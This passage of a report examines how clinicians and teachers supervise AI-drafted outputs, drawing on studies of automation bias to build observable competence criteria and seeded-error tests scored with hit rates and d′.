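| Check a dose against the medication list | 15 | 60 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Search the record for gaps | 30 | 90 seconds | 45 minutes |
| Edit or rewrite the reply | 20 | 90 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Phone a patient or hand over an urgent case | 3 | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
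| **Whole day** | **60** | | **145 minutes** |

The doctor needs 145 minutes but has 90. If she never opens the second window, she saves the 15 minutes for doses and the 45 minutes for gaps, and finishes in 85. The clinic's schedule therefore works only if she skips the checks that would reveal two of the three errors, and she may well start skipping them without deciding to.

An average of 145 seconds per message is probably optimistic. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports on a New York study in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. If 20 seconds is 7% of the time, a reply took nearly five minutes without a draft.

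The clinic also shouldn't expect the drafts to free up the missing time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a trial covering 10,679 replies, in which physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, spent no less time replying, and sent longer replies.

The clinic could close or narrow the time shortfall in three ways. Ninety minutes is enough for the doctor to handle 37 messages with full care, so the clinic could send the other 23 to someone else. It could also give the doctor more time or improve the screen. If a better display cut each dose check to 20 seconds and each search for gaps to 45 seconds, the day's work would fall to about 113 minutes.

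Discussing software that monitors women in labour, Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* that a nominal ability to override the system is not enough if staffing, time pressure or the interface makes critical review unrealistic. A clinic should therefore calculate whether a doctor has time to review the system's output before it writes the competence criteria. Otherwise, it may certify her as able to do a review that she doesn't have time for.

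### From errors to criteria

The analysis of errors leads to four kinds of criteria, and the clinic's doctor needs some of each.

**Subject expertise** is the medical knowledge she needs to recognise the error once she has the evidence. For the clinic, this means knowing safe doses, dangerous combinations of medicines, and the signs of an emergency as patients describe them in everyday words. It doesn't include everything a family doctor knows. Basing the list on the errors keeps it short and shows which parts of her expertise the clinic depends on.

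**System knowledge** covers how this system produces its drafts. The doctor must know that the system has no access to letters from other hospitals. Otherwise, she might reasonably take the draft's approval of ibuprofen as a sign that the drug had been checked.

**Judgement about when to rely on the system** depends on what the clinic wants from supervision. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims of increasing difficulty: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and getting better results from the person and the system together than from either alone. A doctor who rewrites every draft could satisfy a clinic that only wants errors detected, but she has to leave sound drafts alone if the clinic also wants to benefit from them.

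She also has to recognise when a draft isn't worth repairing and delete it quickly, which is a large part of the job. Dartmouth reports that drafts can burden doctors with unnecessary details as well as errors. In the Dutch-language study, clinicians started from a blank page for 42% of 919 replies, and only about a quarter of all the replies used more than a tenth of the suggested text.

**Intervention and escalation** covers what the doctor does after she finds an error. She has to correct it, and in an emergency she has to phone the patient, because even a well-written reply may go unread. If the error recurs, she must also report it to someone who can change the system. A criterion for reporting makes sense only if the clinic has named that person.

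### Task, condition and standard

The criterion "understands the limitations of the drafting system" is typical but nearly useless, because a doctor could meet it by attending a talk, passing a quiz or saying that she understands them. To make the competence observable, the clinic has to specify a task that someone can watch, the conditions in which the doctor performs it, and the standard she has to meet.

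Take the elbow and the blood thinner. The task is to ask the patient about other medicines before approving a new one. The conditions are the clinic's ordinary inbox, the usual pace of about 145 seconds per message, and a record that lacks a recent hospital letter. The standard is that she asks in every case where the message hints at treatment elsewhere, and adds needless questions to no more than one in ten of the other replies. The complete criterion might read:

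> The doctor works through the ordinary inbox at the usual pace. Whenever a message hints at treatment elsewhere, the doctor asks about other medicines before approving a new one. The doctor adds needless questions to at most one in ten other replies.

An assessor can check this without asking the doctor what she understands. The clinic can rewrite its other vague criteria in the same way:

| Kind of criterion | Vague version | Observable version |
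|---|---|---|
| Subject expertise | Has sound clinical knowledge | With the medication list open, corrects every dose that could cause serious harm, within a minute for each draft |
| System knowledge | Understands how the AI works | Given ten messages and no manual, picks out every one where the answer may depend on a document the system cannot access |
| Judgement about reliance | Uses AI critically | In a mixed batch at the usual pace, opens the record for every draft that gives medical advice, and leaves at least nine in ten sound drafts unchanged in substance |
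| Intervention and escalation | Escalates when appropriate | On opening a message that describes a possible emergency, phones the patient or hands over to the nurse within ten minutes, every time |

The figures in these criteria are examples, and a clinic should set its own according to how much harm the error can do and how many test cases it can prepare. But each criterion about checking drafts needs a limit on false alarms as well as misses, in the same sentence or next to it. The criterion on doses, for instance, works only alongside the one about leaving sound drafts unchanged.

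People tend to neglect the conditions, but the wrong ones can make a criterion much easier to meet. In Basu and colleagues' paper, 66% of the scripted scenarios contained a hazard, compared with 8.2% of the real messages. A doctor who finds something alarming in two out of three messages will keep looking. In her real inbox, she may read a dozen harmless messages before an urgent one arrives, which takes a different kind of attention. The clinic should use its own past messages, with names removed, and keep errors fairly rare among them.

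The standard also depends on someone knowing the right answer. The three physicians in Basu and colleagues agreed well on whether a message contained a hazard (kappa 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) and somewhat less on the type of hazard (0.76). If the clinic's own experts disagree about a message, the clinic should leave it out of the assessment or accept more than one answer.

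With criteria this specific, a supervisor may prepare for the three errors on the list and overlook a fourth that nobody thought of. A general criterion such as "thinks critically about AI" might cover the fourth error, but an assessor could not check whether it does. Keeping the list of errors up to date is a better remedy. The clinic could review reported drafts every month, add new kinds of harmful error as they appear, and repeat the analysis whenever the provider changes the system.

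### What published frameworks let an assessor check

Organisations rarely want to write competence criteria from scratch, and several published frameworks describe competence with AI. Few of them are about supervision, and they differ widely in how much of the competence they describe an assessor could verify.

UNESCO's AI competency framework for teachers (2024) has 15 competences at three levels (acquire, deepen and create). Many of its objectives are about knowledge, such as demonstrating a conceptual understanding of how AI systems work. An assessor could test this with questions or by looking at a lesson the teacher planned with AI. A teacher could do well on both and still fail to notice that an AI system had marked an essay too harshly.

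In June 2026, the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a joint AI literacy framework for pupils, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*. Its definition of AI literacy includes attitudes and the creative use of AI as well as an understanding of it. According to Rowe (2026), the framework has four domains (Engage with AI, Create with AI, Manage AI and Shape AI) and describes what learners should be able to do at basic, intermediate and advanced levels.

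An assessor can use these levels to follow a pupil's progress. The expectation that learners should be able to decide when not to use AI is also relevant to supervisors. But a doctor could reach the advanced level without knowing which documents her drafting system leaves out.

Recent lists of clinical competences come closer to describing supervision. Santangelo and colleagues recommend that clinicians be able to identify a system's intended use, recognise cases unlike those it learned from, interpret performance figures and uncertainty, and detect implausible outputs. They also recommend that clinicians explain the role of AI to patients, protect data, document when they relied on or overrode the system, and report incidents. This list is a good check for gaps in one's own criteria. Some items, such as documenting an override, are almost observable already, but "detect implausible outputs"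 still needs a task, conditions and a standard.

*Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) organises clinicians' competences around four questions: what is true, what ought to be done, who the patient is as a person, and what the situation means here and now. The questions may help a doctor reflect on a difficult reply, but an assessor would have little to check, because two doctors could answer all four thoughtfully and send opposite advice.

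Kelly, Forgie and Walker (2026), in *Bridging the Implementation Gap in Medical AI Education*, describe a task that is much easier to assess. A medical student works through an emergency case in a simulated patient record. An AI-generated risk score for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) changes as the student enters different vital signs and illnesses. The student has to write down why they accept or override the recommendation, and then discusses it with a teacher.

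This exercise specifies a task and realistic conditions, but it still needs a standard, since a student can give an articulate reason for a wrong decision. Kelly and colleagues also predict that if regulators add questions about AI to licensing exams without giving students such practice, students will memorise terminology. Nobody has tested this, but it seems plausible.

The European standard for AI ethicists has the most formal structure. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), has eleven competences, including stakeholder management, impact assessment and ethics-based auditing, and a clause on demonstrating competence. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists the final version as published by July 2026. An assessor could ask an ethicist for an impact assessment and judge its quality. But this work belongs largely to the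 systemic and compliance layers, and it would not show how someone handles sixty messages from patients.

| Framework | Intended for | What an assessor could check | What a supervisor's employer must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Teachers | Knowledge of AI; lessons planned with it | Detecting wrong outputs |
| European Commission and OECD | Pupils | Progress through three levels | Nearly everything specific to the job |
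| Santangelo and colleagues | Clinicians | Records of overrides and incidents | Tasks and standards for most items |
| Tambone and colleagues | Clinicians | Little beyond the quality of reflection | Tasks, conditions and standards |
| Kelly and colleagues | Medical students | Decisions in a simulated record | Correct answers and a standard |
| European standard | AI ethicists | Assessments and audits they produce | Checking of individual outputs |

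None of these frameworks can replace the list of errors. They are more useful afterwards, for checking whether the criteria leave anything out.

### Licence, performance or team

Once the clinic has its criteria, it has to decide who must meet them. It could require supervisors to hold a professional licence or to demonstrate their performance, or it could spread the competences over a team.

A licence spares the employer from testing the doctor's subject expertise, because the profession has already examined it. It also binds her to a code of conduct and to a body that can discipline her. The law usually requires a licence for some actions, such as changing a prescription. But no medical licence covers the drafting system, and the evidence on whether licensed doctors catch its errors is discouraging.

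PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the participants did not deal with the errors adequately. The sample was small and came from one hospital system, and doctors may pay less attention to a simulated message than to a real patient. Even so, a clinic that relies on the medical licence alone is assuming that doctors will catch and correct errors in AI drafts, which most of these doctors failed to do.

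A clinic can test that assumption directly by requiring supervisors to demonstrate their performance. The test can also show that a nurse spots emergencies better than some doctors. It takes a moderate amount of time. At the clinic's usual pace, a doctor reviews 20 drafts in about 48 minutes, so each round would take ten doctors eight hours in total, plus the time to prepare the drafts. The main drawback is that the result becomes outdated when the system changes. A mediocre supervisor can also pass by luck, because 20 drafts contain only a few errors.

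Both approaches still expect one person to do everything. Santangelo and colleagues argue that institutions share responsibility for training, credentialing and technical support, and should not shift the whole burden to individual clinicians. Basu and colleagues note that in many practices medical assistants or care coordinators typically see patients' messages before a physician does, so the work is already divided.

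In the invented clinic, the nurse could look through new messages several times a day and make the urgent calls, while a pharmacist checks the doses. This would save the doctor 30 minutes a day. If she also had a screen that halved the time she needs to search for gaps, her daily total would fall from 145 minutes to about 93, just over the 90 she has. Each person would also need fewer competences. The pharmacist has to know about doses and the nurse about warning signs, and only the doctor has to work out what the record leaves out.

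However, people in a team may rely on one another too much. Suppose that the nurse catches 80 of 100 emergencies, and that the doctor would catch 70% of those that reach her. If they work independently, 6 of the 100 get past both. But if the doctor relaxes because the nurse has already looked, and catches only 30%, 14 get past both. That is still fewer than either would miss alone, but more than twice what the clinic would expect from their separate test results. Small practices may also have no pharmacist to consult.

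Most organisations would probably do best with a team in which one named person is responsible for catching each kind of harmful error and has shown that they can do so. The law or the profession may also require that person to hold a licence. A clinic should also assess its handovers, for example by sending a test message about chest pain on an ordinary afternoon and timing how long someone takes to pick up the phone.

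## How much subject expertise a supervisor needs

In most experiments that compare experts with novices, the experts catch more of an AI system's errors but still miss many. A supervisor will notice an error only if she can work out the answer without the system, has the evidence available, and actually works it out. Professional rules tend to assume that a licensed doctor or a qualified teacher will notice when the system is wrong.

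### What qualified people miss

In a study reported by Ashoo (*npj Digital Medicine*, September 2026), junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and 13% of the clinicians caught none. They did no better when more was at stake for the patient. This is probably the more worrying result, since a hospital might hope that its staff check hardest where a mistake would do the most harm.

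In *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025), 137 trainee general practitioners in China judged GPT-4o's answers to questions from a Chinese medical exam. Their overall accuracy was 55%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had chosen half of the questions because GPT-4o's answer or its explanation was wrong. The median trainee caught 26% of the faulty answers and failed to accept 14% of the sound ones.

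The study also reports sensitivity, or d′, which measures how well someone tells good answers from bad ones, regardless of how readily they object. It equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, after both are converted into positions on a normal curve. A person who guesses scores 0, and these trainees averaged 0.39. A doctor who catches 70% of errors and wrongly changes 20% of sound drafts would score about 1.4.

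The trainees were least accurate on clinical cases. GPT-4o also did worst on these, with experts accepting only 44.2% of its responses. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but supervisors may find the remaining mistakes harder to spot.

Neither study included senior doctors. The simulation by Biro and colleagues did use practising primary care physicians, 20 of them from 13 clinical sites. Each missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts on average, according to PC Med Project. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors:

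- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that took a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug

Only five of the 20 physicians noticed the problem with the child's reply, and only one corrected all four drafts. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI system's performance.

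Lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to explain why the physicians missed these problems. Family doctors learn the signs of ketoacidosis and blood clots early, and most of these physicians would presumably have recognised them in a patient they saw in person. The researchers suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. But every physician saw a draft with every message, so the simulation can't show how many of the same problems they would have missed without one.

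### How an expert notices an error

An expert can form her own answer and compare it with the system's. If the two differ, she has a reason to look again. A novice can't make this comparison, so she has to judge the system's answer largely by how convincing it sounds.

An experiment on skin disease, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, supports this account. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, made diagnoses with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the tool was right and lowered it by about 21% when the tool was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the tool gave bad advice with a convincing rationale.

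In a study led by Orson Xu, medical students followed wrong advice more readily than experienced physicians did. Xu says that an expert can test an explanation against what she already knows, whereas for someone less experienced "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them". *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses worse, and correct ones gave no significant improvement over having no explanation.

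But physicians too deferred more to the tool if they saw its answer before forming their own, especially when an explanation came with it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an ideal in which the clinician forms hypotheses first, treats the system's output as one item of evidence and investigates any disagreement. No study in the review tested whether patients have better results when doctors work this way.

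This advice takes little effort to follow for a short message from a patient. The doctor reads the message, decides roughly what she would say, and only then looks at the draft. With a long record or a summary of twenty studies, forming an independent answer means redoing most of the work, and Ashoo asks why anyone would then use the AI system at all.

### Errors that do not stand out

Expertise helps less when a wrong answer looks right. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026) describes a large calculus course in which an AI model answered students' questions and the instructor verified the answers. The model's errors were "often subtle rather than overt". A mathematician can find such errors, but she has to follow the derivation line by line, which takes far longer than seeing that the answer is well laid out and uses the course's terms.

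Supervisors can catch other errors only by checking a document, which they may not open. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), an interview study, one teacher had an AI system write a twelve-question test and then compared it with the textbook. Only three or four of the questions matched. All twelve could have been good questions, so a teacher who knew the subject very well but didn't check the textbook might well have approved them. Another teacher warned of the opposite problem, that a colleague who doesn't know the subject might pass on wrong content because its structure is so polished.

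These teachers were describing their own practice, and nobody counted the errors they missed. In *Between scientific accuracy and technological innovation*, Gat, Usher and Barak (2026) asked 60 middle-school science teachers to rate questions and answers that ChatGPT had produced, but did not count missed errors either. The teachers rated simple questions highly and saw conceptual gaps and vague wording in those that required more thought. This shows that teachers can criticise such material when they are given time and instructions to do so in a workshop, but not that they would do so while preparing their lessons.

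When a system misses something, its output gives the supervisor nothing to check, so she has to search the whole case herself to find the omission. A pilot study in *Radiology* used eye-tracking cameras to examine how such omissions affect mammogram readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted the same images twice, six weeks apart, first alone and then with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool did not mark.

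On those 14 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. They also fixed their gaze on the images a little less often with the tool, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. False marks did much less harm. In healthy cases that the tool had marked, the readers' specificity (the share they correctly left alone) rose from 21% to 39%.

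The 21% figure is very low, so most readers found these images suspicious even without the tool, which makes the rise less surprising. The study is small and the differences in gaze are slight, but it suggests that supervisors can dismiss a wrong mark more easily than they can find something the system left unmarked. A warning missing from a draft reply may be similarly hard to notice.

### What seniority adds

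*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of junior and senior experts. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten of these supplied ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

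| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists scored nearly the same when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy while the system worked well could hardly have told who was the better supervisor. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated between five and six of the 12 mammograms correctly, which was less than half but roughly double the two to three that the inexperienced radiologists rated correctly.

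These figures don't exactly measure how often radiologists caught wrong suggestions, because a radiologist could reject one and then choose another wrong category. The radiologists also didn't rate the same images without a suggestion, so we can't attribute the entire drop to automation bias.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, in 20 scans. They read each scan once with a commercial AI tool and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the tool had marked a harmless feature, such as a loop in a normal vessel, as an aneurysm. Three of the readers were residents with a year or less of experience, three were board-certified radiologists, and three were board-certified neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain and nerves.

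Each group made 30 ratings of the wrongly marked spots. Residents were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of the 30 ratings without the tool, but in only 7 when they saw the false marks. The general radiologists went from 18 to 14, which could be due to chance. The neuroradiologists stayed at 19.

On these spots, the residents did as well as the neuroradiologists until the software disagreed with them. They lacked the confidence to keep their own reading, or perhaps the knowledge to explain why the mark was wrong. The false marks also affected patients, because the residents recommended a further MRI scan 21 times instead of 9.

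Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested 28 clinicians on breast cancer diagnosis with AI advice. Neither their performance nor the trust they showed in their behaviour depended on age or experience, but a study of 28 people could easily miss a moderate effect of experience. The experiment also reported diagnostic accuracy, which can be the same for two clinicians who handle wrong advice quite differently, as Dratsch and colleagues' table shows.

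In the other, much larger study, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave more than 1,300 teachers in Greece identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark. They randomly varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient and whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI system. They measured how far each teacher's revised mark still was from a fair one. For harsh marks, this gap was 22% larger under the AI label, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference.

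Since the work and the mark were the same, the teachers' ability to grade can't explain the effect of the label. EducationHQ's *Teachers more likely to trust AI than humans even when it's wrong* reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The age result fits the idea that experience helps, but the degree result goes against using qualifications to choose supervisors. Both are correlations, and teachers with postgraduate degrees may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

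I expect a senior professional to catch more errors than a junior one in most fields, perhaps up to twice as many, but still to miss a large share. The evidence on senior people is thin. The false-statement study, the Chinese study and the trial by Teng and colleagues included none, so their very low scores shouldn't be applied to consultants or head teachers. Kim and colleagues' most experienced group had three people. Sánchez also concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or limited designs, which can't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

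### Years of practice and narrow specialisation

The neuroradiologists in Kim and colleagues' experiment had both more years of practice than the other certified radiologists (8 to 18, compared with 5 to 6.5) and more training in reading brain scans, so the experiment can't show which of the two protected them. This matters to hospitals, which may have to choose between a general radiologist with twenty years of experience and a newly qualified neuroradiologist.

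A few findings suggest that specialisation has an effect of its own. *Integrating AI into clinical education* cites earlier research in which most general practitioners failed to reject an AI system's wrong diagnoses of skin lesions, but those with knowledge of dermatology did better. This seems to conflict with the *Nature Medicine* experiment, where primary care physicians' performance on skin disease held steady. The tools, the cases and the order in which doctors saw the advice may all have differed, so the results may not actually conflict. Neither result shows how dermatologists would have performed.

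The expertise used to check an AI system's work can be as narrow as knowledge of a single paper. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), scientists judged an AI system's answers to questions about papers they had written themselves. Three of them helped to draw up a list of error types, and ten more from various fields of science and engineering helped to refine it. The study used such people partly because some errors take deep knowledge of the field to detect. For instance, a fluent summary might say that an experiment ruled out two explanations when the paper's author knows that it ruled out only one. The study classifies errors, so it gives little idea of how many a colleague in the same field would miss.

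Knowing many facts may matter less than being able to reason with them. In *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, 211 second-year economics and management students at a UK business school assessed an AI-generated answer as part of their coursework, and only 20% found the false content. Those who did tended to have strong academic results, interpret and write well, and be sceptical about AI. Rote application of knowledge was less useful. Although the study was of students, it suggests that an employer should ask a prospective supervisor to argue about a case as well as recall the guideline.

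### What expertise cannot tell a supervisor about the system

Many of Kim and colleagues' readers assumed that the makers of the aneurysm software had tuned it to miss very little, and they worried little about aneurysms it might have overlooked. The assumption was reasonable, since missing an aneurysm is worse than marking a harmless loop, but experience with brain scans could not confirm how the software was tuned. The researchers had chosen the scans for their correct and false marks, so the experiment didn't test what happens when such trust is misplaced. The mammography readers' fall from 71% to 39% gives some idea of what can happen.

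A neuroradiologist needs someone to tell her how often her version of the software misses aneurysms, and what size and in which arteries they tend to be, so that she can look for those herself. Otherwise she may be least careful in the cases where the software is most likely to miss one.

General familiarity with AI doesn't seem to fill this gap. The Greek teachers who were confident with technology challenged the harsh AI grades least. In the Chinese study, trainees who often used AI applied stricter standards to its answers, but stricter standards lead to more objections to right and wrong answers alike, so this doesn't show that the trainees were better at telling the two apart. AI literacy training also didn't protect the 44 physicians in the randomised trial that Ashoo cites and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes.

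None of these studies varied seniority, specialisation and system knowledge separately. To do so, researchers could recruit specialists and generalists with similar years of practice and give half of each group a one-page briefing on where the tool fails. Until someone runs that experiment, an employer can't know how far a good briefing would make up for a lack of specialisation.

### Recognising an error and then following it anyway

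Supervisors sometimes assess a case correctly but still act on an AI system's mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents read breast images alongside an AI system's estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, some residents still chose the correct BI-RADS category, but in 19.4% of those cases they changed their recommendation for the patient to fit the estimate. The reverse, a wrong category with the right recommendation, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations.

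These were trainees, and senior doctors may be more willing to keep to their own judgment. But two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark they didn't believe in, because of the possible legal consequences. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of a positive AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify any disagreement. A hospital that wants its experts to override the software should tell them in writing that it will back reasoned decisions to do so. It should also judge supervisors by what happens to the patient, since a test based only on the BI-RADS category would have missed this failure.

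### When a generalist is enough

The expertise a supervisor needs depends on what it takes to detect the AI's errors. Ashoo divides checking an AI-generated medical answer into three steps, each harder than the last. The supervisor first checks that the cited sources exist and contain what the answer claims. The supervisor then checks that the system has interpreted them correctly, including their limitations and the patients they excluded. The last step is to check that the conclusion follows from the evidence as a whole and suits the particular patient.

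A careful generalist with access to the sources can do the first step, and software can help by displaying the relevant passage. The second step requires someone who understands the research methods. At the third step, the recommendation may be wrong even if every citation is genuine and every sentence is defensible. Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on how well physicians catch such errors.

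The same reasoning applies outside medicine. The table gives my own judgement of who could catch some typical errors, and employers should test it before relying on it.

| Error | What would reveal it | Who could probably catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Dose higher than the prescription | Medication list beside the draft | Nurse or pharmacist |
| Outdated vaccination advice | Current official guidance, one click away | Any clinician |
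| Invented reference in a literature summary | The library catalogue | A research assistant |
| Test question outside the syllabus | The prescribed textbook | Any teacher of that subject and level |
| Child's ketoacidosis taken for a stomach bug | The patient's message, read before the draft | Family doctor |
| Subtle error in a calculus solution | Working through each step | Someone who could teach the course |
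| Harmless vessel loop marked as an aneurysm | A trained eye for brain arteries | Neuroradiologist |
| Overstated finding from a specialised experiment | Knowledge of how the method can fail | Researcher in that specialism |

In the first four rows, a good tool shows the supervisor the evidence, and she only has to make a fairly simple comparison. A senior specialist might even do worse at these if she is sure of the answer and doesn't look at the evidence. In the last three rows, the evidence is already visible but only someone with the right training can interpret it, so a better display won't make a generalist an adequate supervisor. If the system is more accurate than the specialists, even their independent answer is a weaker check.

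Generalists also have to know when a case is beyond them. To judge this, one teacher in the interview study made it a rule to read the primary text first and use AI only once the topic was clear. If a teacher can't follow the textbook chapter, someone else should check the AI-generated worksheet on it.

Specialists are scarce, so it makes sense to use them only where they add something. In the study by Kim and colleagues, residents detected all the aneurysms with the aneurysm software, compared with 69% on their own, but they also accepted too many of its false marks. A hospital could let residents do the first reading with the software and have a neuroradiologist review each scan for which they want a follow-up. She would catch many of the needless MRI referrals but not the aneurysms that both the resident and the software had missed, so the hospital would also have to send her a sample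 of the scans the residents had passed as normal.

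## How to test whether a person can supervise an AI system

The most direct way to test a supervisor is to mix known errors into an AI system's outputs, then count how many errors she catches and how many correct outputs she changes unnecessarily. Seniority and specialist training only roughly predict how well she will do. But experts need many hours to prepare such a test, and a short one doesn't reliably distinguish a good supervisor from a mediocre one.

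### What a checklist leaves open

A checklist is easy to use, but a supervisor can satisfy it without catching any errors. Langer and colleagues point out that someone can always add another requirement to such a list, about the supervisor's skills or the maximum length of a shift, for example. They also warn that without testable standards virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can argue afterwards that it chose the best one possible.

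Testing people on real outputs costs more, but it shows the organisation how many errors its supervisors miss and lets it compare ways of organising the work. For instance, half the doctors could see the medication list beside the draft, while the other half have to open it in a second window.

A checklist is enough to confirm whether something exists, such as a named person who receives reports of bad AI drafts, but testing whether a doctor notices wrong doses requires showing her drafts that contain them.

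### Preparing the test

In the invented clinic described earlier, a doctor reviews 60 AI-drafted replies to patients a day. The clinic could test the doctor with 60 drafts, 20 with a seeded error (a known mistake that the clinic has placed there) and 40 that are correct. It should draw the drafts at random from its past messages, so that the test is as monotonous as a normal day's work.

The best errors to plant in a test are ones the system has made itself. If the clinic hasn't collected enough, it can produce more by withholding a patient's medication list and having the system draft the reply again. A physician can also alter a correct draft by hand, but the sentence she changes may stand out from the rest.

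The errors planted in the test should come from the clinic's list of harmful errors. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated each error in AI-written visit notes from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. A clinic could use the same scale and plant only errors rated near the top.

Some of the planted errors should be omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, says these may be particularly hard to notice. AI reviewers also have trouble with them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Several AI systems together found 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. A clinic that plants only false statements will therefore probably overestimate how well its doctors catch errors.

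The test also needs to include kinds of errors the doctor hasn't practised on. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) tested professional airport screeners on prohibited items from their training system and on new ones. The screeners caught 79% of the familiar items but only 58% of the new ones, and wrongly stopped 9% of harmless bags.

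At least two physicians should then independently review all 60 drafts, including the 40 that are supposed to be correct. If the system makes an error in 4% of its drafts, one or two of those 40 probably contain an error, and a doctor who caught it would be wrongly marked as raising a false alarm. The clinic should drop any draft on which the reviewing physicians can't agree.

The test should include some correct drafts that look wrong at first, such as one with an unusually high dose that is right for the patient. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of how well people work with AI, recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, arguing that a test that counts only the errors caught rewards people for being suspicious.

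The doctor may know that the batch contains planted errors, but she shouldn't know which drafts they are in or how many there are. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed AI-written briefs and looked up more of the figures when it was told that errors were more common. People may well also check more when they expect more errors.

The doctor being tested should have only the time she has at work, which in this clinic is 90 minutes for 60 drafts. The AI reviewer in that experiment caught 32% of the faulty briefs when it could look up one figure, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine. Extra time would probably inflate a doctor's score in the same way.

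### What counts as a catch

In their simulation of AI-drafted replies, Biro and colleagues checked whether the error was still there when the physician sent the message. This is a good rule, because a doctor who notices a problem but sends the draft anyway hasn't protected the patient. Likewise, a false alarm should mean that the doctor changed medical advice that was already correct, and changes of tone shouldn't count.

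A doctor can also remove an error by luck, for example by rewriting every draft. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI systems that supervise other AI systems, deals with this by recording "right-reason hits", which are rejections that name the actual fault. The clinic could ask the doctor why she changed certain drafts, but it should wait until the end of the test, since asking earlier would prompt her to look harder.

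### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose the doctor corrects 14 of the 20 errors and changes the advice in 6 of the 40 correct drafts. Her hit rate is 70% and her false-alarm rate is 15%. Her sensitivity, or d′, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.52 − (−1.04) = 1.56.

Here z is the position on the normal curve, where 50% is 0. The formula is based on the idea that every draft arouses some suspicion in the doctor, and that drafts with errors arouse more on average. She objects when her suspicion passes a threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. In theory d′ stays the same, because it measures how much the two kinds of draft differ in the average suspicion they arouse.

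Percentage correct is easier to explain but can be badly misleading. The table compares this doctor (A) with one who rarely objects (B) and one who sends everything unread (C). The fifth column shows how often each would be right in a real inbox where 4% of drafts contain an error, if their hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

| Doctor | Errors caught, of 20 | Correct drafts changed, of 40 | Right decisions in the test | Right decisions in the inbox | d′, corrected |
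|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 6 | 80% | 84% | 1.50 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 80% | 98% | 2.01 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 67% | 96% | 0.27 |

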